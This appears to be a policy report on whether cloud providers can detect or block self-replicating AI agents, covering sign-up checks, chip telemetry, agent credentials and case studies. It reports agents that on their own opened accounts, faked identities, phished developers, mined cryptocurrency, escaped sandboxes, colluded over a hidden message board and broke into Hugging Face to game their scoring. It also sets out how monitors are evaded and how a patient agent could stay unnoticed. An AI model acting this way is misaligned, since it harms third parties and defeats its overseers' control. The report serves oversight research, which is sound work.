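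The 2025 scores are therefore out of date, and they are most likely to be misleading for the later steps. Palisade's 81% success rate at replicating onto hacked computers dates from May 2026. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate end to end in simplified tests. Neither result shows whether an agent can open a cloud account, because an agent that breaks into a machine doesn't need one.

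Other experiments also start after the sign-up. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) followed agents through a whole replication on a cluster of servers set up like a company's own. An agent had to notice that its service needed attention, decide to copy itself, start a working replica and confirm that the replica had solved the problem. The researchers had already granted it access to the cluster's resources, so an experiment like this can show what an agent might do inside an employer's account, but not whether a provider would have let it open one.

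### Accounts that agents opened on the live internet

The best recent evidence on sign-up checks comes from two accidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in cybersecurity tests had opened accounts on real websites without being asked.

The agent in Anthropic's case was Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models. While trying to win a hacking exercise, it decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free number and tried to buy one. According to a later Anthropic analysis, it also tried credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency, without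 success. It finally opened the account with an address from another free email service that PyPI accepted.

The model never met the phone and payment requirements, but this didn't stop it because it could use another email service instead. The same could happen with computing power. If one cloud company requires a phone number and a valid card while another accepts an email address and offers free servers, the first company's checks mainly affect which company the agent uses. A layer of checks therefore protects a replication ban only as well as it works at the least careful provider that can run the copy.

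Such an agent also has plenty of time to search. Anthropic reported that the runs in its incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In 2023, one security check and one confusing web page were enough to stop an agent.

In AISI's case, the agents were deliberately given internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, again running on Mythos 5, created several fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It used them to press a project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The agent got past GitHub's measures for detecting automated sign-ups, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

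More important for provider controls, the agent then left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts. Agents in separate runs found the messages and used the accounts without having to pass a sign-up check. Even a perfect check would have covered only the first agent, unless it had stopped that agent from opening the accounts.

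Neither incident tested cloud sign-up. PyPI and GitHub accounts are free, and a company renting out expensive machines has more reason to check its customers. The developers' usual cyber safeguards were also off, and unsanctioned behaviour occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's test. Still, these agents faced real websites with real defences, which *RepliBench* could not include.

### How well the tests represent a real sign-up

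Simulated services probably make sign-up look easier than it is. A real provider may compare a new customer with known fraudsters, change its website without warning or have an employee review a suspicious application. AISI acknowledges that its evaluations simplify the real actions, and that delays, costs and problems connecting different systems could lower performance outside the laboratory.

Simulation can also make agents look less capable. In *RepliBench*, AISI saw models notice that they were in a simulated environment and then refuse to continue, skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, or claim to have finished without doing anything. AISI often could not fine-tune the models or build a harness for each task, so an agent whose owner had done both might score higher.

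The second problem is that *RepliBench* tests parts of replication separately. AISI chose this design to support arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability, but the design makes high scores hard to interpret. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate, or that it would try.

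Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps. It would complete all four about 13% of the time with one attempt at each step, and almost always with ten. How many attempts it gets depends largely on whether failures have consequences, such as a closed account or a warning to other providers, which a benchmark of separate tasks doesn't measure.

An average score can also hide a step that a model always fails. A model could score perfectly on 19 of 20 task families and still be unable to rent a server if it failed an identity check in the last one and every provider required that check. However, many providers currently don't ask for identity documents.

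The tests also leave out human accomplices. *RepliBench* included simulated people whom an agent could persuade to give it money, but none who would show their own passport on its behalf. This omission probably matters more than how well any model can forge photographs.

### Stolen accounts and willing people

A sign-up check examines the customer only when they open the account. Afterwards, the provider recognises them by a password, security key or API key, and anyone who has these credentials can act as the customer. If an AI agent takes over an existing account, the provider's records will still show the original customer's genuine name, valid card and successful face check.

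A willing person can pass the identity check on the agent's behalf. The document is real, the face matches and the company exists, so better forgery detection would make no difference. The person might be running the agent as an experiment, earning a fee or helping what they believe is a legitimate business.

Repeating the face check during the life of an account would help against account theft, because the thief would need the original customer to appear again. It would help much less against a person who willingly appears whenever the provider asks, and it would interrupt the many legitimate businesses whose servers run for months without anyone logging in.

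Checks still have some value in these cases. A person who willingly helps an agent leaves their name with the provider, so the police have someone to question, and that risk may deter people who would have helped anonymously. A theft victim may notice the bill. Both methods catch an agent after it has started, and they work better against a few copies than against thousands spread over many accounts. They also depend on people paying attention, and an owner who has forgotten about an agent may overlook its bill.

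### Which layers held

Email confirmation gives the least protection. Mythos 5 got past it on the live internet. The GitHub incident suggests that automated bot detection is also unreliable, although a security check deterred a much weaker agent in 2023.

Phone number and payment requirements were more effective barriers. Mythos 5 obtained neither a phone number nor the money for one, but this was a single run in which the model had other things to do and stopped trying once it found an easier way. *RepliBench* can't settle whether phone verification stops AI systems, because reading a code from a simulated text message is easier than getting a real phone number. The payment barrier would also disappear if the owner had already given the agent a card.

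No model tested in spring 2025 passed the document check. That result is more than a year and a half old, and AISI's forecast suggests that it shows only what older models could not do. Repeating the test with current models would cost relatively little, and governments could use the result to judge whether to require a light identity check for every infrastructure account.

None of these experiments tested a live face check, company records, a spending limit, a chip quota or a usage review. Tests of the last three may be the most useful, because those controls still apply when an agent uses somebody else's account. But if the stolen account belongs to a large company, its limits may already be high enough for hundreds of copies, and a few extra servers may not look unusual.

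## What a provider can tell from watching a workload

Once an agent has access to an account, whether its own or somebody else's, a provider can find it only by watching what the account does. Without reading customers' data, providers can tell how much computing a customer uses, for how long, and often whether the customer is training a model. But a replicating agent mostly runs inference, as many legitimate programs do, and providers can't tell from these measurements whether a person is responsible for the workload.

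### What providers already measure

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers in 2023 and 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. The table lists the records that providers already keep, although only some keep the chip measurements.

| Data | Examples | What it can show | How easily a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, IP address, device | Who claims to own the account | Much of it is easy to fake |
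| Billing records | Hardware rented, hours used | Scale and duration | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Type of work, and which machines work together | Possible, but probably slows the work |
| Chip measurements | Use of processor cores and memory | Type and amount of work | Possible, but probably slows the work |

Providers don't normally look at the code, data or models on their machines. Their terms generally allow it only if it's needed to keep the system running, the customer has given permission, or a legal order requires it.

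Billing records are a provider's most reliable evidence, because a customer can't use a chip without renting it. If an account rents eight chips for 30 days, it can use at most 5,760 chip-hours, whatever the software does. Heavy traffic between two accounts suggests that they are working on the same job, and a shared payment card suggests that they have the same owner.

A provider can measure much less if an agent has copied only its harness. It sees a cheap, mostly idle machine that regularly exchanges small amounts of encrypted data with an AI company, just as it would if a shop were running a customer-service bot.

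An employer can look more closely at its own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that staff run without permission. On a Windows machine, it combines the list of running programs, the open network connections and the recently looked-up internet addresses, because each is ambiguous alone. Most of this information is inside the customer's machine, where a company that rents out bare virtual servers doesn't normally look.

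*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes combining information about what an agent writes, what it spends on infrastructure and how it was deployed. This is still a hypothesis, and different companies usually hold these three kinds of information.

### Telling training from inference

Training leaves a recognisable physical trace. During training, a chip runs data through the model (the forward pass), works out how each weight should change (the backward pass) and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward, training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

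In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such differences to build a classifier that detects training. They recorded nine measurements every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and mistook about 3% of other work for training.

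The researchers then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier, for example by slipping small amounts of training between batches of inference. After learning from other disguises, the classifier caught most new ones. It did worst against an attacker who could study how it worked, catching 43 to 87% of that attacker's disguises that it hadn't seen before.

Whoever controls a chip's software could falsify the measurements it reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, and their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28 to 69%.

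These results are encouraging for governments that want to detect secret training. They are much less useful for enforcing a replication ban, because even a perfect classifier would correctly label a replicating agent's work as inference and would not flag it. The classifier could detect a copy that started training itself on rented chips, which the Beijing red line on self-improvement also forbids, but an agent can replicate without training anything.

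Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect undeclared work. The operator declares what a chip will run, an inspector records the electrical current the chip draws while running it, and software then flags any current that doesn't match. The software had no examples of hidden training to learn from, but it detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson placed among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

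With this method, the inspector doesn't need to know in advance what replication looks like, but an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. A second copy of a declared agent would run the same model in the same way, so it would probably match the recording and raise no alarm.

The customer also has to declare every activity it runs. When Kimpson omitted one permitted activity, reading prompts, from the recordings, the software flagged every instance of it. A few AI companies might manage complete declarations under a treaty, but ordinary cloud customers rent general-purpose servers so that they can run whatever they like.

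### Finding one job spread over many accounts

Compute structuring is the splitting of a training run among several accounts or providers to stay under a reporting threshold, which Egan and Heim feared developers would do. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect it. If the method also worked for agents, providers could find a population of copies even when each copy was too small to notice.

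The analysis assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, and that those providers can measure each job's size, speed and network traffic. It also assumes that the providers know who their customers are and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, using code numbers instead of names if necessary. Finally, it assumes that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more to train would be out of date.

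Seferis and Fist's method first sorts jobs using thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one to catch the pieces of a divided run, so they suggest 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26.

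For each customer, the method then adds up the jobs that might be training. It includes jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the combined size or speed is too high, the customer is inspected.

Seferis and Fist did not test this method on real or simulated jobs. They argue that it must work if their assumptions hold, because splitting a training run doesn't reduce the computing it needs, and disguising the run can only add activity. Pieces that run in parallel also have to keep exchanging updates, which creates traffic. They acknowledge the method would fail if developers learned to train the pieces almost independently. Researchers have already cut the traffic by a factor of about 500, though only for small models on four servers.

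### Whether the method would find small agents

The argument relies on facts about training that don't hold for a population of agents. A developer can split up a frontier training run, but the whole run still has to reach a minimum size. A replicating agent has no such minimum, because even ten copies count as successful replication, and it can add more whenever it finds somewhere to run them.

Each copy would also be far below the thresholds. Heim and colleagues estimated that 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. At that rate, an agent using eight H100s would need more than 18 years to reach even the lower threshold of 10^24.

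Copies of an agent don't need to exchange data either, so the traffic test usually wouldn't detect them. The exception is a model too large for one server. Wijk's hypothetical ten-terabyte model would run across 20 servers, and at the speed he thought feasible, a connection between them would carry about 40 terabytes a day. If the servers belonged to different accounts, that traffic would probably stand out.

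A more basic problem is that the method adds up jobs by customer. A company training a frontier model usually has a known name, but an agent that has opened 50 accounts under 50 stolen names looks like 50 customers. And since a small agent can run almost anywhere, thousands of providers would have to share information instead of fewer than ten.

Providers could still use some of the method to look for accounts that share a card or a device, and for rented servers that sign up for more servers elsewhere. They could compare their findings under code numbers, as Seferis and Fist suggest. This would find an agent that reused the same details, but a more careful one could fake many of them.

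Seferis and Fist also accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs. This is practical because only a few companies have the money for frontier training, and an occasional unnecessary inspection is a small burden. Many more legitimate customers run small agents.

### Why running unattended is weak evidence

Ordinary customers now run AI agents for long periods with no person directing or reviewing them, so an unattended workload, though an obvious sign to look for, is weak evidence of self-replicating AI. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that agents carry out real transactions and start further agents, mostly without continuous human supervision. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others sell hosting specifically for agents, according to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025).

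A provider can't directly observe whether anyone is supervising an agent. Even if nobody has logged in to its server for a month, the owner may be reading the agent's reports in a chat app every morning. Logins don't prove supervision either, because an agent that nobody owns can log in to its own server.

Other signs are ambiguous too. A growing number of servers may mean that an agent is spreading or that a start-up is gaining customers. Unattended operation can help narrow a search when a provider already has another reason for suspicion, but much of what customers now pay for also runs unattended.

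### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider has one million accounts running agents around the clock, and ten of them contain unowned agents, for which no person or organisation is responsible. The provider's detector catches 95% of unowned agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are illustrative, but they are generous, since Rahman and Tajdari had a false-alarm rate of about 3% on the much easier question of whether a chip is being used for training.

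The detector would catch nine or ten of the unowned agents. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,990 accounts, or about 10,000. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each flag, reviewing them all once would take 5,000 hours, roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

Catching all ten unowned agents would barely change that proportion. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes a much bigger difference:

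| Other accounts wrongly flagged | Number of false flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About half |

Human reviewers could probably cope with an error rate of 0.01%, or one mistake per 10,000 accounts. If a provider closed flagged accounts automatically, about half the closures would be mistakes even at a rate of 0.001%. Heim and colleagues thought a 5% error rate might be too high for identifying large training runs, which involve far fewer customers.

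Continuous monitoring adds to the problem because each hour is another chance for a mistake. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which would be manageable for one chip. At that rate, a million chips would produce more than 110,000 false alarms an hour, though such a short test gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

A provider could run a second test on the flagged accounts. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 100 false flags and nine correct ones would remain. The mistakes would probably be related, though, because a small firm that pays in cryptocurrency and never logs in might look suspicious on both tests.

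Starting with a smaller group of accounts may help more. Suppose eight of the ten unowned agents are among 10,000 new accounts with no verified owner. The original detector would flag about 100 innocent accounts in that group and seven or eight of the agents, so about one flag in 14 would be correct. Identity checks at sign-up could therefore make later monitoring more useful, except against agents in stolen accounts.

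The flags would also be more reliable if unowned agents were common. If there were 10,000 of them among the million accounts, about half the flags would be right, but the replication ban would already have failed on a large scale.

### Asking who answers for an agent

False alarms do less harm if the provider starts by asking all 10,000 flagged customers to confirm that they are responsible for what they are running. Most legitimate owners could answer in a minute, and some would discover an agent they had forgotten. An agent could reply to an email by itself, so a person would need to confirm, perhaps through a live face check.

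It is easier to establish who is responsible for an agent than what the agent intends, which no chip measurement can show. Several proposals would have owners record their responsibility in advance.

An agent identity credential is a digital certificate that can connect an agent to its owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that existing systems for naming and finding agents don't connect them to a legally liable human. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system for agents in China that would make this connection. Owners prove their identity once, then register a cryptographic key for each agent and accept a credential linking the agent to them. However, sub-agents that reach their tools through the same server as the parent agent inherit the link automatically, which is convenient for the owner but means they don't have to approve every new agent.

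Credentials that expire could deal with forgotten agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of an owner who dies while the agent keeps running. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, that agent would lose its authority when its credential expired or when it had gone too long without checking in. An agent with unclear ownership couldn't register at all. Expiry works only if a person has to renew the credential, because an agent that can renew its own could keep its authority indefinitely after its owner died.

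These systems require customers to prove who they are, register every agent, protect its key and keep the credential up to date. An operator who doesn't want to be found can rent from a provider that doesn't require these steps, or register one agent and give its copies the same key. Otsuka and colleagues note that nothing can enforce an agent's uniqueness unless its identity depends on particular hardware. They cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that already run agents on shared keys, so sharing one wouldn't look unusual.

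Verifiable execution records show what an agent has done. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the owner publishes a document describing the agent's model, tools and methods of proof. Each output comes with evidence that this set-up produced it. If the agent uses an AI company's model, an independent notary service takes part in the encrypted connection and certifies the exchange without reading it. In the paper's tests, using the notary typically added 15 to 80% to the time for a first message. By the 32nd message, each one took roughly two to seven times as long as without the notary.

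Grigor and colleagues wanted to protect people from a dishonest host that fakes or alters an agent's outputs, whereas a provider enforcing a replication ban has to worry about a dishonest customer. The provider would depend on that customer to publish the set-up, use the notary and hand over the proofs. The proofs cover only the outputs that someone chooses to deliver, so an operator could present a flawless record of an agent's bookkeeping and leave out the server the agent rented.

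*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) comes closer to controlling replication itself. It starts from the observation that permission to buy something doesn't settle what the agent may do with it. An agent might have permission to spend $20 on an isolated machine that can only read data, but receive one with administrator rights and access to outside networks, even though the payment and delivery were in order.

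Under their scheme, anything an agent acquires goes first to a broker, a program that quarantines it while checking what it can do and whether accepting it would break an overall limit, such as one active sub-agent per owner. The agent can use the resource only after this check, and only through the broker, so it never holds the password or key. The limit also covers free servers and multiple accounts with the same owner, which a spending cap could miss.

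Zhu and Wang tested the scheme in 18 cases, using containers (isolated software environments) in place of rented machines. Both legitimate requests went through, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start. If Alice had used such a broker, BobClaw could have rented a server but could have run a copy on it only if her rules allowed one.

The scheme is meant to hold even if the agent is working against its owner, but it doesn't protect against the owner, who has to send every acquisition through the broker and keep the agent's passwords there. An owner can avoid the broker by giving the agent a payment card and an ordinary cloud login. Zhu and Wang state that resources acquired outside the system are beyond its scope.

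From the outside, a rented server running an agent looks much like any other server, so a provider can't refuse every agent that lacks a credential or a broker. It could instead require a verified owner for every account. A company that sells inference can check agents more easily, because it could demand a credential with each request. But an agent running an open-weight model on rented chips avoids this check.

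### How confidential computing limits inspection

Customers can encrypt data when they store or send it, but an ordinary program has to decrypt it in memory to use it, and whoever controls the machine could then read it. Confidential computing uses hardware to shield a running program's memory even from the provider. It also lets the customer verify which software is running. AMD, Intel and Nvidia sell data-centre chips with this feature.

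Many customers who hide their workloads from the cloud provider have nothing to do with replication. Bodea and colleagues give the example of a company that uses agents to check sensitive employee and transaction records. Their system, Omega, protects an agent's code, model and data even if the cloud company is malicious or has been hacked.

Omega can run many agents inside one protected virtual machine. The provider sees one machine, so it would have no new server to record if an agent started a copy of itself inside. Omega enforces rules about what agents may do and keeps a tamper-resistant log. But the customer and the agent's supplier write the rules, and the provider can't read the log unless somebody shares it.

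A provider can no longer check such a customer's code or data, even if the police have given it good reason to. It still has its billing records and can measure network traffic. It can also switch off the machine, since Bodea and colleagues do not try to keep agents running against the provider's wishes.

Some physical measurements should also work when memory is encrypted. The chip still draws power, so an external sensor like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used could probably distinguish training from inference. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes another method, which uses timed cryptographic puzzles to reveal whether a chip is busy with a large job. Neither method would show who is responsible for an agent.

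The same hardware could also help with oversight. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use it to prove a single fact about a workload, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. A customer might also prove that a protected machine runs only a particular agent, under a rule against making copies, and a provider could require this proof before renting the machine out. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that these techniques still needed full validation in real data centres. An operator who refused to provide the proof could still rent an ordinary machine, which providers don't normally look inside either.

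## Incidents that show what monitoring has caught and missed

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents mined cryptocurrency on one company's training servers and broke into another company's systems, and human thieves ran up large bills on stolen AI accounts. A cloud company's controls were the first to detect the mining. The victim of the break-in noticed it after about two days, and the victim of the best-documented theft noticed after about three weeks. Nobody has reported that an AI system set up a working copy of itself in any of these cases, so they are evidence about unauthorised computer use and only indirect evidence about replication.

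### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

A research team affiliated with Alibaba was training ROME, a model for programming and other long tasks, by letting it attempt tasks with real tools and rewarding success. Each attempt was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the team first learned of a problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which filters network traffic, flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

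The team first suspected a misconfigured server or an outside hacker. But the violations kept returning at irregular times, across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code. The agent had diverted AI chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, using a method that can let outsiders get past the firewall. Nobody had asked the agent to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

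This is the clearest case of a provider's control working, but the firewall detected only the mining traffic, a familiar kind of abuse. The team had to work out from its own logs that an AI agent was behind it. If an unowned agent had rented the servers, the alert would have gone to the agent, and nobody would have checked it against the logs. Alibaba Cloud could still have closed the account for unauthorised mining, but if a copy had only run inference, there would have been no mining traffic for the firewall to flag.

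The team doesn't say how long the mining lasted before the first alert. Its paper is the main evidence for the episode, and neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from Axios for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. In AISI's breakdown of replication, mining belongs to the first step, obtaining resources. The outside connection might have helped an agent keep access to a machine, but the team doesn't report that any agent copied itself.

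### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal library. They used that library to post messages to each other, and later to get out of the sandboxes. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's incident report.

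| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other in the library during training, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26 June–4 July | Gained administrator control of the library | An alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but they advised that the test need not stop |
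| 4–5 July | Used the library so heavily that it failed | An alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the library offline and fix it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, returned to the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the break-in but didn't know who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July started an investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

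METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

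Many of them had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

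Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and identify related ones. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the detection to 13 July, two days after the intruding agents first got into the company's production systems.

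That response was fast for a break-in, but the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. An agent trying only to start copies of itself would have had about a day before anyone reacted. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

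OpenAI took longer, although it had more information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards. Its monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders correctly traced the activity to the ExploitGym test but misjudged its importance, probably because scanning a network during a hacking test looked like part of the agent's task. A cloud provider would face the same difficulty more often, because it knows less about what each customer's software is supposed to do.

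The alert that finally started the investigation concerned OpenAI's own systems. While following it up, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those logins during its own response. Neither company could have confirmed the connection from its own records alone, which supports having providers compare findings, as Seferis and Fist proposed for hidden training runs.

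According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the breach, but they were not running during these tests. OpenAI has since made such monitoring mandatory for sufficiently capable models. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that activity that triggers a severe alert now stops automatically unless a person clears the alert within 30 minutes.

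This rule is a useful template for a replication ban because it doesn't depend on anyone being awake. But only whoever runs the model can read its reasoning. A company that sells inference could do this for copies of a harness, but a company that rents out bare machines could not. An operator running an open-weight model on those machines could leave the monitor out.

Anthropic's agents went unnoticed for even longer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its past tests, and that it found models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April. The first break-in therefore went undetected for at least eleven weeks.

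### What the compute providers saw

The Hugging Face attack involved a cloud provider, Modal. One agent found an application that a Modal customer had left open to the public without a login. The agent took control of the customer's container, ran its own code there, and used the container to relay traffic and reach Hugging Face's systems. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been breached.

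An identity check would not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer and the agent never opened its own. A chip quota or spending limit might not have helped either, since relaying traffic takes little computing power. Modal might have noticed unusual connections from the container if it had known what was usual for that customer. According to OpenAI's report, OpenAI's own investigation found that the container had been used.

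In May, during an unrelated training run, other OpenAI agents had used exposed logins to start a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. The method resembles what BobClaw did for Alice, but the program only passed on web traffic, so it was not a copy of an agent.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the Hugging Face attack to distinguish events that people often confuse. He writes that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but that "full escape" remains hypothetical. The distinction matters here because it was OpenAI that increased the number of agents, by launching tens of thousands in several batches during the test. The new agents found the message board and joined in, and most activity stopped when their runs ended.

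On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. A ban on copying doesn't cover this kind of reuse, and a provider wouldn't detect it by counting running agents. Closing an agent's account may therefore not be enough. Somebody also has to cancel every login the agent might have stored and search the places where it might have left instructions for other agents.

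The shutdown was also slower than one might expect from a company that controlled the machines. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all workloads using the research model and its close relatives. On 29 July they found and stopped another version that had been receiving little traffic. Nothing suggests that it was hiding. The company overlooked this version for six days despite having full access, so a cloud provider searching its customers' accounts for a copy will probably do worse.

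### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A few months earlier, METR had studied a scenario closer to replication. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI.

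METR grouped the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The companies therefore could not rely on their safeguards, including monitoring, to prevent a small deployment. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

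This was a judgement about what could happen, and METR did not report finding a rogue deployment. The exercise is also weaker evidence because companies could withdraw without public notice and remove private information from the report, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central.

The Hugging Face incident partly tested that conclusion four months later. OpenAI had started the agents on purpose, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but the people in charge did not know what the agents were doing together. The agents' message board ran for about eight weeks before OpenAI removed it on 5 July, and agents had built another by 8 July. Their activity was therefore harder to stop than a deployment that collapses as soon as somebody notices it, but it depended entirely on OpenAI's machines and on OpenAI starting new agents, so it ended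 when the company stopped both.

### A stolen key and $600,000 of credits

In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, which let software use an AI company's models and charge METR's account. They used publicly available models for three weeks, consuming credits that would have cost about $600,000, although the AI company had given them to METR for free. METR (2026) disclosed the theft at the end of August. It describes the thieves as external attackers and distinguishes the theft from cases of AI agents misbehaving in tests.

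The theft began on a server that a METR researcher had rented from Amazon to run agents for work. A flaw in the researcher's own software switched off the login page without warning, so anyone on the internet could use the system for several days. An attacker found the system, got an agent to reveal the key, and added a way to get back in.

METR's own staff eventually realised that a large increase in usage did not come from any of their experiments, and told the AI company. METR gives several reasons for the delay. It often runs huge experiments, so heavy use and odd error messages were normal. It paid nothing for the credits, so it received no bill. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key.

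Both providers involved had genuine customers. Amazon had rented a server to a researcher, and the AI company was serving a respected organisation known for heavy use. Nothing in METR's account suggests that either provider raised the alarm. A limit based on METR's usual spending might have stopped the theft, but that spending was so irregular that the limit would have had to be high.

The thieves stole inference, which a copied harness has to buy, although this theft was not replication either. They used about $28,600 of inference a day. If a small agent needed $20 of inference a day, that amount would have kept about 1,400 copies running for three weeks. The copies would also have needed servers, which could have cost a few dollars a month each.

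### What cryptomining and stolen AI accounts suggest

For years, criminals have mined cryptocurrency in the cloud by opening free trial accounts under false names or taking over paying customers' accounts. They run the mining software until somebody stops them, and the provider or the customer pays the bill. A replicating agent on a rented machine would also have to get an account it shouldn't have, start its software, keep it running and find another account when the provider closes the first one.

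Thieves now treat AI accounts the same way. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a case investigated by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which unauthorised use of stolen keys cost nearly $1 million before the victim contained it. Unit 42 also found that criminals pass stolen keys to grey-market services within minutes of getting them. A developer quoted in the discussion under TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* described a bill that was normally $180 a month but reached $82,000 in 48 hours, nearly 7,000 times the usual daily spending.

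A provider should be able to spot an increase like that easily without knowing anything about the software involved. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* notes that some AI companies detect the abuse, automatically log the affected users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage. So provider controls can work against stolen accounts when the thief's usage is heavy. The large losses show that these controls often take effect late, or that the provider leaves the customer to deal with the abuse.

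The comparison is less reliable if the agent is patient. A thief expects to lose the account soon, so they try to use as much as possible before then. Miners have the same incentive because they earn in proportion to the computing power they use. An agent that wants to keep running has a reason to use little. A $5 server would add less than 3% to a $180 monthly bill, and the account's owner might never ask about it.

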